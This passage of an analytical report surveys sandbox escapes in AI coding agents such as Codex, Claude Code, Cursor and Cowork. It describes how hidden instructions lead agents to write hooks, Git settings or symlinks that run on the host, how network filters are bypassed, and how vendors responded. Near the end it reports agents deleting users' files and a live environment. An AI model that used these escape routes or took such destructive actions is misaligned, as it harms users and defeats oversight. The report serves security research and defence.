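Codex kept a list of commands it treated as harmless and ran them without approval and outside the sandbox. One was a Git command for viewing past changes. With certain options, it can also write a file, but Codex checked only the command's name. In *GitPwned*, Fogel (2026) used this command to change the project's Git settings so that another program would run the next time the developer reviewed changes. In Pillar's demonstration, Codex asked for approval before downloading a file but not before running this command.

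This is an enforcement flaw, so the fix was narrow. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in a commercial vulnerability database, Codex now also inspects the command's options and asks for approval unless the command only reads. OpenAI received the report on 7 January 2026 and released the fix on 4 February. The flaw has no CVE, according to the entry, so a count based on CVEs would miss it despite its severity score of 8.6.

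Fogel would accept removing Git from the list, even though this would lead to more approval prompts. Checking options keeps the number of prompts down, but developers have to examine each of Git's many options.

### Privileged local services

Developers' machines run many background services, such as databases, build tools and Docker. A sandbox profile limits which kernel operations the agent's own process can use, but not what a service outside the sandbox does when the agent sends it a request.

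Docker is an especially powerful example. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a sandboxing tool for coding agents, notes that only trusted users should control Docker, according to Docker's own documentation. In July, the tool's developer stopped giving agents access to Docker unless the user asks for it and sees a warning.

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used the stricter, deny-by-default profile. Lisichkin (2026) found in *One Docker socket to rule them all* that an agent in each could still reach Docker Desktop and use it to read and change the user's home folder, which commonly holds passwords and access keys. The attack needed network access because macOS treats a connection to Docker's socket as network traffic. In Cursor, the user had to switch that access on.

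The three vendors received nearly the same report but reached different conclusions. Cursor accepted it as a serious flaw. OpenAI agreed that it had not intended the behaviour, but said this was not an escape from the default sandbox because Codex's current permissions block such sockets unless a user explicitly allows one. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug.

OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a user who grants access to a powerful service has overridden a protection. But Lisichkin describes testing Codex with the sandbox on and general network access enabled, and few users would expect that setting to expose their home folder. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI tightened the permissions after Pillar's test, though neither side confirms this.

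Lisichkin also says, without giving figures, that Docker Desktop is on "basically every Mac" that runs these agents. But NVD's *CVE-2026-73218*, the US government's entry for the Cursor flaw, says that an attack also requires a second Docker-related developer tool.

### How serious are the flaws?

The clearest disagreement is over Antigravity. Google accepted both reports as valid and praised them as "of exceptional quality", but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user, or rely on the user trusting a project that contained hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that Google had not patched either flaw.

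Some of Pillar's evidence supports Google. The attack on Antigravity's Seatbelt profile works only if the user has switched off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has set the agent to run commands without asking. The task file attack works only if the user restarts the editor. Both also depend on the model following a hidden instruction, which it often doesn't do. When Pillar reported the Codex flaw, the company screening reports for OpenAI could not reproduce it at first because the model refused. Pillar's posts describe demonstrations by its researchers, not attacks on real users.

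Pillar replies that these conditions are part of ordinary work. Developers constantly open code written by strangers. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex in which the user only had to ask the agent to assess a third-party library. Fogel argues that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the software around it has to be safe when it complies. Anthropic's measurements of repeated attacks are consistent with this.

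Google's case is stronger for the Seatbelt flaw than for the task file. The Seatbelt flaw requires the user to give up a default protection, although Lisichkin is probably right that people tired of approving commands do so. The task file works with Secure Mode on and requires only that the user restart an editor, which people do anyway. Other vendors' scores also suggest that such conditions need not make a flaw minor. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) shows that the Docker flaw in Cursor scores 7.7, which counts as high, even though the score already accounts for special conditions and some user involvement.

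Severity labels don't reliably show whether a product needed changing. In a separate case, Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed a flaw within three days of hearing about it from Manifold Security, another security company. Cursor then closed the report as merely informative and published no advisory.

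Pillar has a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells a product that records which files an agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox later ran them, and it advises buyers to ask vendors for that kind of record. This is a reason to be cautious about its broader claim that companies need such monitoring. It casts less doubt on the individual flaws, because the vendors reproduced or accepted most of them and Cursor and OpenAI released fixes.

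Other researchers have found similar problems. *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, by Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, described some in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot earlier in 2026. Grith reports that in September Manifold published eight ways to run code through Git's helper setting in seven coding agents, and that four were still unpatched. Those attacks did not need the agent to write the setting, which could arrive with the project. Like Pillar, these researchers work for security companies, but they found the problems independently and in a wider range of products.

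### Would a stronger sandbox have helped?

The four flaws involving project settings would remain even if each vendor had moved its agent into a microVM and shared the project folder with it. The agent would still write the same file into that folder, and the editor on the host would run it. The Codex flaw would also remain if commands on the trusted list still ran outside the sandbox, because the microVM would not contain them.

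A microVM would probably have stopped the other two. A program inside it would run on a different kernel, so it could not use the macOS features that Antigravity left open. It also could not reach Docker on the host unless someone had connected the two. Lisichkin argues that isolation which shares the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents, and these two flaws support that view. Lisichkin acknowledges in the post about the task file that the other five need a different remedy.

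For those five, the vendor has to change what happens outside the sandbox. Cohen proposes running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands, or at least showing the user the command and the file it came from before running it. Cursor's Git extension could ignore helper programs when it examines a new project, and its Python extension could stop running interpreters automatically. A more general approach would attach restrictions to the files an agent writes, so that the restrictions still apply when another program opens those files.

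Each of these changes removes some automation that developers rely on. An editor that asks before running each project setting would bring back many of the prompts that vendors introduced sandboxes to avoid. The prompts would be most useful if the editor could distinguish the agent's files from the developer's and ask only about the agent's.

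## Which escapes came from faults in the sandbox's own code?

Researchers have found dozens of flaws in how coding agents enforce their restrictions. The flaws were in the code that identifies which files to protect, separates harmless commands from dangerous ones and decides which servers the agent may contact. They could affect even users who had chosen strict settings.

### Settings files that the agent could create

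The project settings file that Claude Code loads at startup can contain hooks, which run on the host. To stop sandboxed code from adding hooks, Anthropic made the file read-only inside the Linux sandbox, but this protection worked only if the file already existed. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) explains that code in the sandbox could create the missing file and put hooks in it, which would run with the host's privileges when the user restarted Claude Code. Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate, who found the flaw, point out that the file is missing by default, so most projects had no protection.

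The flaw, CVE-2026-25725, affects versions before 2.1.2 and scores 7.7 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic received the report on 5 January 2026 and released a fix on 21 January. It paid a bounty on 6 February, the day the CVE was published. The record lists no known exploitation.

Kalendarov and colleagues call this kind of attack "configuration-based sandbox escape". The name describes the method, since the attacker writes a configuration file, but it can mislead readers about the cause. The fault was in Anthropic's code, and the user had not loosened any settings. The code correctly protected a neighbouring settings file, which shows that Anthropic intended the restriction and got one condition wrong.

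The same researchers found a similar gap in Codex. If a project had no Codex settings folder, Codex's file-writing tool could create one without asking the user. Settings in that folder could switch the sandbox off at the next start, or name a program for Codex to run outside the sandbox after each turn. With the second method, the sandbox still appeared to be on.

OpenAI closed that report as "informational" on 24 February, eight days after receiving it, because prompt injection was out of scope and changes to the settings file need the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues answered that prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and that their demonstration showed no approval request when the folder was missing. OpenAI did not reply. Its point about approval would have settled the matter if it had been true of new projects, the kind used in the demonstration.

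Google gave Gemini CLI's sandbox container write access to the settings folder in the user's home directory. Those settings apply to every project, and the folder also holds the token that logs the user in to Google. This is a boundary design error rather than a failed check, because Google shared a folder that it should have kept out of the sandbox. Google acknowledged the report on 7 January, but 90 days later it had neither released a fix nor told the researchers whether it accepted the finding.

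In DeepSeek Harness, a program for running AI agents, an agent could switch off its file sandbox without waiting for a restart. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reported in September that text supplied by an attacker could lead an agent to do this without the user's approval. Releases from 0.1.2-alpha.2 onward fix the flaw.

### Network filters

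Code that can send data to any server has little need to break out of a virtual machine. Vercel, which sells sandboxes for running AI-generated code, makes this point in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. It lists several paths that filters have missed, three of which match flaws that researchers have reported in other companies' products.

Some sandboxes can be escaped through the domain name system (DNS), which translates server names into numerical addresses. A sandbox may block all ordinary connections but still let programs look up names, and a program can hide data in the names it looks up. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reports this weakness in the sandbox of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks security research group where Hadad works, published the finding on 7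 April 2026, along with a way to expose credentials.

GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in sandbox-runtime, the package behind Claude Code's sandbox. If an operator approved no domains, the package did not properly enforce the network restriction. An empty list should be the strictest setting, so the fault lay in how the code interpreted it, though somebody investigating a leak might have blamed the operator for forgetting to fill in the list. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

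The third arises when two components read the same server name differently. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, reported on 20 May that Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, had found such a flaw in Claude Code. A specially formed name made the filter approve a connection it should have refused, so code in the sandbox could send credentials or source code to any server on the internet. Anthropic had already fixed the flaw by then, without a CVE.

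The security startup AIR found a flaw in Vercel's own filter for Vercel Sandbox. Code in the sandbox could present a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While checking the certificate, that server would contact a second server, which the attacker controlled, and pass data to it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that AIR published the finding on 12 October, before Vercel had a patch. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. The flaw seemed to be old, and although AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited it, the company could not rule that out.

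The filter did what Vercel built it to do, although news reports described this as a filtering flaw. The sandbox contacted only approved servers, but an approved server could be made to act on the sandbox's behalf. This is a boundary design error, which probably explains why it is hard to patch. Vercel can correct a faulty comparison in its own code, but it does not control how every server its customers approve will handle a certificate.

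Nine days earlier, Vercel's chief executive had confirmed an isolation flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, according to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026). Paulos Yibelo, who found the flaw, said it gave full control of the host. The weakness AIR found in the network boundary gives an attacker far less, but an attacker could have used it to steal a password from the sandbox.

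Some sandboxes also handle the keys an agent uses to log in to other services, and faults in that code can leak the keys. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents. An add-on "kit" that the developer had approved once could send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

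### A sandbox inside JavaScript

In addition to the operating system's limits, Codex can run JavaScript in a restricted environment created by software. Such an environment is meant to hide powerful functions from the code inside it. It is hard to build well because the code and those functions are often part of the same running program.

Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in the Codex sandbox. If a user had Codex process a project containing malicious JavaScript, the code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's rights. Zero Day Initiative, which is run by the security company Trend Micro and reports vulnerabilities to vendors, informed OpenAI on 24 February.

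OpenAI had reproduced the behaviour by 6 April but rejected the report a week later as outside the scope of its bounty programme. Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted a date for the fix, not payment. OpenAI answered that the vulnerability was "not in the default Codex product surface". The advisory came out on 28 April without a fix, and its only advice was to restrict use of the product.

OpenAI's last answer justifies giving the flaw lower priority, since fewer people would have the affected feature, but it doesn't justify leaving it unfixed. A bounty programme's scope determines only what the company pays for, and users who had turned the feature on would still expect its sandbox to work.

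### Command and path checks

The largest set of findings concerns the checks that decide what an agent may do without asking. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks counted the reports they had sent to makers of coding agents. The table combines their three tallies.

| Product | Command checks | File access | Sandbox escapes | Total | CVEs |
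|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Cursor | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Codex | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Kiro (AWS) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Other products | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 11 (10 not yet public) |
| Total | 26 | 42 | 13 | 81 | 17 (10 not yet public) |

The totals are sums of the rows; the slides themselves give 43 file access reports and 18 CVEs. The counts don't show which products are worse, because Ashkenazi and Tsukerman may have spent longer on some than on others, and a product without a sandbox cannot have a sandbox escape. The third column also understates the number of escapes. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman explain that an agent's trusted commands and file tools usually run outside the sandbox, so most of the flaws in the first two columns also let an attacker get around it.

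A command check has to predict what the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, will do with a line of text, and this is hard. Because of a bug, Google's Gemini CLI always used an old Windows shell. For that shell, its filter checked only the start of the line, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one. Google then improved the filter to find every command in the line. But PowerShell, the newer Windows shell, is a full programming language and can run code without using anything the filter recognised as a command.

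Other products have made similar mistakes. In February 2026, OSV's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Command Injection via Piped sed Command* (2026) recorded CVE-2026-25723, a flaw that also scores 7.7. Claude Code failed to check one combination of two common text tools, so attackers could bypass its limits on writing files. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) also mentions GuardFall, a mismatch between how filters and the Bash shell read commands, which researchers found in 10 of 11 open-source agents. Because the flaw is so common, the approach itself is probably at fault.

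Checks on file names have a similar weakness, because an operating system may accept several names for one file. A vendor can block the usual spelling of a settings file's name but miss a version with different capital letters, or a shortened name that Windows still accepts for old programs. Claude Code blocked commands that moved a file directly into its settings folder, but Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found several indirect ways to get the same result.

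Adding a sandbox can also create new flaws. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location. In several agents, a sandboxed command could create a link to a forbidden place but could not write through it. The agent's file tools, which couldn't create links, ran outside the sandbox and could write through existing ones. An attacker who controlled both could write outside the project, though neither was much of a danger alone. The agents checked where a link led before writing, but most of those tested handled one case wrongly, which let an attacker create new files anywhere the user could.

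Another flaw of this type turned up in Claude Code in November 2026. *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox* (rulestack, 2026) describes CVE-2026-88968, which let code in the macOS sandbox redirect an edit to a file outside the project in versions before 2.1.251. As long as commands run inside the sandbox and file tools run outside it, the vendor has to keep two sets of rules consistent.

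### Approving one file and changing another

An attacker can also put a symbolic link in a project before the developer downloads it. The agent then asks to edit what looks like an ordinary project file, but the change goes to a sensitive file elsewhere, such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer. On 8 July 2026 the security company Wiz published GhostApproval, a set of findings about this attack in six products. Hyrax's *AI Coding Agent Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports how each vendor responded. Hyrax sells a tool for reviewing code written by agents, so it gains from alarm about agents, but the responses it lists are specific.

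| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0; CVE-2026-50549, severity 9.8 |
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in version 1.69.0 of its language server, with a security bulletin |
| Antigravity | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Anthropic rejected the report, then said an earlier version had added warnings |
| Augment | Acknowledged; no patch by 8 July |
| Windsurf | Acknowledged; no patch by 8 July |

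Windsurf wrote the file before it showed the user the buttons to accept or reject the change, so clicking "reject" undid the edit rather than preventing it.

Anthropic told Wiz that the finding "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. That would be a good argument if the prompt had named the file being changed, but a user who approves an edit to a harmless file has not approved an edit to a different one. Anthropic later said that Claude Code had warned about such links since version 2.1.32, released in February, and that versions from 2.1.173 warn before writing to sensitive files. These warnings are a sensible remedy, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the user's approval was enough.

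### Claude Cowork and the virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, runs Claude Code inside a virtual machine, which isolates it more strongly than the per-process limits used by most of the products above. But in July 2026 two companies published attacks on Cowork, and the attacks were less alike than they appeared from the headlines.

On 23 July, Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack on Cowork sessions running locally on a Mac. In these sessions, the virtual machine had write access to the Mac's files, but only its administrator account was supposed to be able to use that access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the researchers used a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-46331, to gain that account, and could then reach anything the Mac's user could. The flaw has a severity of nearly eight out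 of ten. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI said the attack took a connected folder and one short message. The company estimated that about 500,000 people had been exposed.

Anthropic relied on the virtual machine's own kernel to protect the Mac's files, so one bug in that kernel was enough to expose them, even though the hypervisor had not failed. SharedRoot has two causes, an isolation flaw in the kernel and a boundary design error in what Anthropic shared with the virtual machine. A kernel update would fix the first, but the next bug of the same type would allow the same escape.

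Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no direct fix. That is difficult to reconcile with its stated goal for its sandboxes, "to set a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most users are no longer exposed to the problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default. Local sessions remain for existing desktop installations, but on individual plans only for tasks started on the device before 6 October 2026.

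Armadin, a security company that sells attack simulations, reported the other attack, which targets Cowork on Windows. A service on the host passes requests to the virtual machine and accepts them only from programs that Anthropic has signed. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Armadin loaded its own code into one of those signed programs, then found that the service did not check two of the values in a request. One value let Armadin run commands in the virtual machine as administrator, and the other switched off the network filter.

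Armadin reported this on 20 March and tested it on version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop. Anthropic replied on 24 March that the report did not qualify as a security issue, because an attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

The reply is sound for an ordinary personal computer. Malicious software running under the user's account can already read the user's files and send them away, so breaking into a virtual machine on the same computer gives it little more. Armadin's code also started on the host and took control of the virtual machine, which is the reverse of a normal escape. The published chain has no step from the virtual machine back to the host, so "full sandbox escape" overstates the result.

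This argument is less convincing for a company that expects malware to get in sometimes and installs security software on its employees' computers to catch it. Anthropic confirms that this software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. An attacker who moves into the virtual machine can therefore work undetected by that software and, with the filter off, send data to any server. The attacker gains no new access to the user's files, but does gain concealment, so a company could reasonably want Anthropic to close the gap.

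The reply would also fail if an attacker could get those two values to the service without first running code on the host. In a local session, Cowork's plugins and the part of it that reads web pages and files run on the host, outside the virtual machine. If an instruction hidden in a document could make one of them send a harmful request, the attacker would only need Cowork to read that document. Armadin did not show such a route, but the missing checks would make the route more damaging if somebody found one. The Claude Code settings flaw also shows that code in a sandbox can sometimes cause code to run on the host later.

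None of this reasoning applies to SharedRoot, which began inside the virtual machine with a message to the agent, the situation a sandbox is supposed to handle.

### What vendors accept, and what they announce

As with the Docker Desktop flaw, vendors reached different conclusions about another group of similar reports. On Windows, several agents looked for helper programs in the project folder before looking in the system's own folders, so a fake copy in a downloaded project could run on the host. In Gemini CLI, the search for the container software itself had this weakness, and Kalendarov and colleagues showed that the fake program could run before the sandbox had started. Hyrax lists four responses to this type of flaw:

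- AWS fixed it in version 0.11 of Kiro, with CVE-2026-10591 and a severity of 8.8.
- GitHub issued CVE-2026-29783 for Copilot's command-line agent and paid a bounty, then lowered the severity to "low".
- Google acknowledged the problem in Gemini CLI and gave no date for a fix.
- OpenAI closed the report on Codex as "Not Applicable".

The four products differ, so the risk may not have been equal in all of them, but those differences probably don't explain the whole gap between a rating of 8.8 and one of "not applicable". The security consultancy NCC Group reported in a paper published the day after GhostApproval that people inside the vendors disagree about what counts as intended behaviour and what counts as a vulnerability.

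Prompt injection is the most common reason vendors give for rejecting a report, and the weakest. Vendors add sandboxes partly because models sometimes follow bad instructions, so rejecting a report because the model was deceived leaves the sandbox's main purpose untested. It is more reasonable to reject a report because the attacker already had equivalent access, provided the vendor has checked that the access is equivalent.

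A vendor can also respond to a report by changing its documentation instead of its code. AWS did this after a report about a "sandbox mode", according to the outcome quoted in the newsletter tl;dr sec. The company said it would not make a fix and would rewrite its description of the mode. The researcher received a $100 voucher for AWS merchandise. Accurate documentation helps new customers, but it would help people who had already built on the old description only if they noticed the change.

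Silent fixes create a different problem, because users never learn that the product was unsafe. Guan told Lyons that the hostname flaw was the second sandbox bypass in five months that Anthropic had fixed without a CVE or an advisory for Claude Code. The earlier one, the empty-list bug, had a public advisory, but it was listed under the sandbox-runtime package, where Claude Code users would be unlikely to look. People whose software updates automatically may not have been at risk for long. Companies that test updates before installing them need an advisory, both to know that an update is urgent and to check whether any data leaked through the flaw.

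Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVEs. Only seven of their 81 reports had a public CVE when they gave their talk, and six of those were for Claude Code and Cursor. These two products look worst in the public catalogue partly because their makers list more of their flaws there, which is one way that missing CVEs distort any count of causes.

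## How permissive are the defaults, and how often do users turn protection off?

A flaw in a sandbox's code matters only when the sandbox is running. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all approval prompts. Codex and Cursor have a sandbox on by default, but each has a setting that turns it off.

### What each product ships with

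The table compares the defaults for work on a developer's own machine. The entries come from Anthropic's sandbox documentation (October 2026) and permission guide (November), OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (as of June), and Cursor's *Run Modes* (as of November). A "reviewer" is a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

| | Claude Code (Oct–Nov 2026) | Codex (June 2026) | Cursor (Nov 2026) |
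|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sandbox on by default? | No | Yes | Yes, for shell commands that can work inside it |
| Where can commands write? | Anywhere the user can. With the sandbox on, only the project and a temporary folder | The project and temporary folders | The project and temporary folders |
| Is the network open? | Yes. With the sandbox on, each new domain needs approval | No | Only to a built-in list of sites and any the user adds |
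| When does it ask the user? | Mainly after the reviewer has blocked several actions | Before an action leaves the project folder or uses the network | When the reviewer blocks an action and the agent still wants to take it |
| What removes the protection? | "Bypass permissions" skips the reviewer and nearly all prompts | "Full access" removes the sandbox and the prompts | "Run Everything" removes the sandbox and the reviewer |

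Codex is the strictest of the three. In a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo, it recommends a read-only mode. By September, users of OpenAI's desktop app also had to enable full access in the settings before it appeared in the permissions menu, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of the company's permissions guide. The open-source editor Zed has defaults similar to those of Codex. Its agent's terminal cannot write outside the project or use the network.

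Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, as Anthropic openly states, and whether that is permissive depends on what users expect. Its fallback behavior when the sandbox is turned on is more clearly permissive. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has changed another setting. A user who asked for a sandbox would expect the program to stop instead.

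The defaults are also weak on read access. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes files holding passwords and keys. Cursor's agent can also read files outside the project by default. Blocking network access limits the damage by making it harder for code to send out the passwords it reads.

### Settings that vendors tightened or loosened

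OpenAI removed Codex's "full auto" option, which ran the agent inside the sandbox without approval prompts. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that the option never appeared in the program's help text but that many people used it in scripts. OpenAI also changed the sandbox on Linux and Windows to fail closed, so that it blocks denied paths instead of allowing them.

Claude Code users can forbid the agent to retry failed commands outside the sandbox. Before Anthropic fixed the problem in version 2.1.285, a project's own settings could override that choice, so anyone who downloaded a stranger's project could have lost this protection.

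Other changes loosened the defaults. Cursor's first sandbox, in version 2.0, ran commands without network access, according to the company's *Agent Sandboxing*. The current default allows connections to nearly 100 addresses, mostly sites that supply packages and programming tools. They include GitHub and several cloud storage services, which accept uploads as well as downloads.

By November 2026, Anthropic had also added a variable that turns off one of the last prompts in bypass mode, the one shown before commands that delete critical folders such as the user's home folder. The variable's name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions". Anthropic recommends setting it only in an isolated environment that contains nothing the user needs to keep.

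### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them were watching its progress rather than checking each step.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with about 93% in the company's earlier data. However, they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, though many of those rejections were probably because users wanted a different solution, not because they spotted a danger.

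A careful user might approve nearly all of a coding agent's requests to leave its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed permission to leave it. OpenAI's reviewer model refused seven of the 720. If about 1% of requests deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive person would also approve about 99% of them.

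Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people notice the rare dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

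The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers whose own files are at stake, so people may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands in real work. The decline during a session is consistent with fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with a reviewer model, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. Even so, the failure rate is high enough that prompts alone look like poor protection.

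Sandboxes reduce fatigue by cutting the number of prompts, and Claude Code's cut them by 84%. Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). The two companies counted different things, so the figures do not show which sandbox works better.

### How many users switch protections off?

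Anthropic's data on Claude Code, some of it dated June 2026, give the best picture:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.
- 5% had a rule allowing every shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing.
- 62% had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
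- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. As many as 48% of active users, or as few as 24%, could therefore have had broad rules. The share of users with approval rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

The 62% figure is less alarming than it looks because it combines people who turned off all prompts with people who got tired of approving one harmless command. The 25% figure is more useful, but it counts sessions rather than people, and it includes any sessions inside a container or virtual machine, which is where Anthropic tells people to use bypass mode. Anthropic does not say how many sessions ran that way or how many users have turned the sandbox on. Without those two numbers, nobody can calculate from its data how often Claude Code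 runs with no effective boundary.

Broad approval rules can also weaken a sandbox that is on. In Claude Code, a rule that approves a command also approves retrying it outside the sandbox, with no further prompt. If a user has approved every Python command, any that fail inside the sandbox can run again with the user's full rights, even though the user may believe the sandbox confines them. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, ignores such broad rules, but they still apply in the older mode that asks the user.

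OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users had allowed all commands beginning with the word "python" to run outside the sandbox. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals. These users work for the company that makes Codex, so a lack of information is unlikely to be the main cause of these settings.

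### Why people loosen a sandbox that works

Many ordinary programming tasks need access that a strict sandbox blocks. Installing a package requires the network, and running a test suite often requires a database. Trębacz and colleagues report that the resulting interruptions drive users to grant full access or set rules that are far too broad, and can make long unattended sessions impossible.

In *Claude Code Sandbox*, the development company makandra tells its developers to let Claude Code use every socket on the machine. Sockets are channels through which programs on the same machine exchange data, and makandra's test suites need one to connect to a local database. The sandbox cannot allow access to only that socket. The company considers the risk acceptable because Claude Code otherwise could not run the tests or would have to leave the sandbox more often.

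Opening every socket to the agent is a reasonable choice on a machine with few services. But if Docker is also running there, the agent can use Docker's socket to take control of much of the host. The developers then lose much of the sandbox's protection even though they left it on. This is an override, but they wouldn't have needed it if the sandbox could open a single socket.

Claude Code users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that this is risky when an exempted command takes its instructions from a file in the project, because the agent can edit that file to choose what runs outside the sandbox.

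The safer setting is sometimes the more annoying one. A user reported on Cursor's forum that commands kept asking for network permission even though the default mode already allowed common package sites. The reply in *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working* confirmed the behaviour. The agent requests general network access without being given the list of allowed sites, so Cursor treats the request as exceeding the user's settings. Allowing all network access stops the prompts, which gives users who only want to install packages a reason to do so.

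Codex's cloud service handles package installation better. It installs what the project needs during a setup phase with network access, then removes any secrets the setup used and, by default, cuts off the network before the agent starts work. This works when the developer knows in advance which packages the task requires, but an agent that finds partway through that it needs another still has to ask.

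### Damage without a sandbox

Agents have caused serious damage without escaping a sandbox. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) counts at least ten publicly documented incidents in six products between October 2024 and February 2026. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, and it took these incidents from other people's reports. The count covers only publicised incidents, so it is weak evidence of how often they happen.

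Two of the clearest cases involve Claude Code. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that it had deleted every file his user account owned on a Linux system, even though he had left the permission prompts on. In December, a Reddit user asked it to clean up packages in an old project, and it deleted their entire home folder, including saved passwords. Claude Code's sandbox would normally have blocked both deletions, because it stops commands from writing outside the project.

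Docker lists a third deletion under the same heading, but it belongs in a different category. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with at least 15,000 family photos, which he recovered from iCloud. Cowork's first version ran inside a virtual machine and could reach only the folders the user had shared with it, so the photos were probably in one of those. If so, the sandbox worked, and the agent misused access it had been given. Anthropic lets Cowork users share a folder so that the agent can edit files but not delete them, which would have saved the photos.

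A sandbox on a laptop also does little to limit the agent's access to other systems. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division used the company's own agent, Kiro, to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their spending. Kiro had the engineer's access to the live system. It deleted the whole environment to rebuild it, and the tool was down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame, citing "a misconfigured role" and saying any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The company then began requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems. Amazon's explanation is compatible with its critics', since the role gave too much access and Kiro used it badly.

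Attackers can also use the switches that remove protection. In August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q on the victim's machine, started it with the safety prompts switched off, and told it to search for passwords and keys. The malware already had the developer's rights and could have read these without an agent, but using one saved the attackers from writing their own search program. A survey of users' settings would have missed this because no user had chosen to loosen them.

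### Locks that users cannot undo

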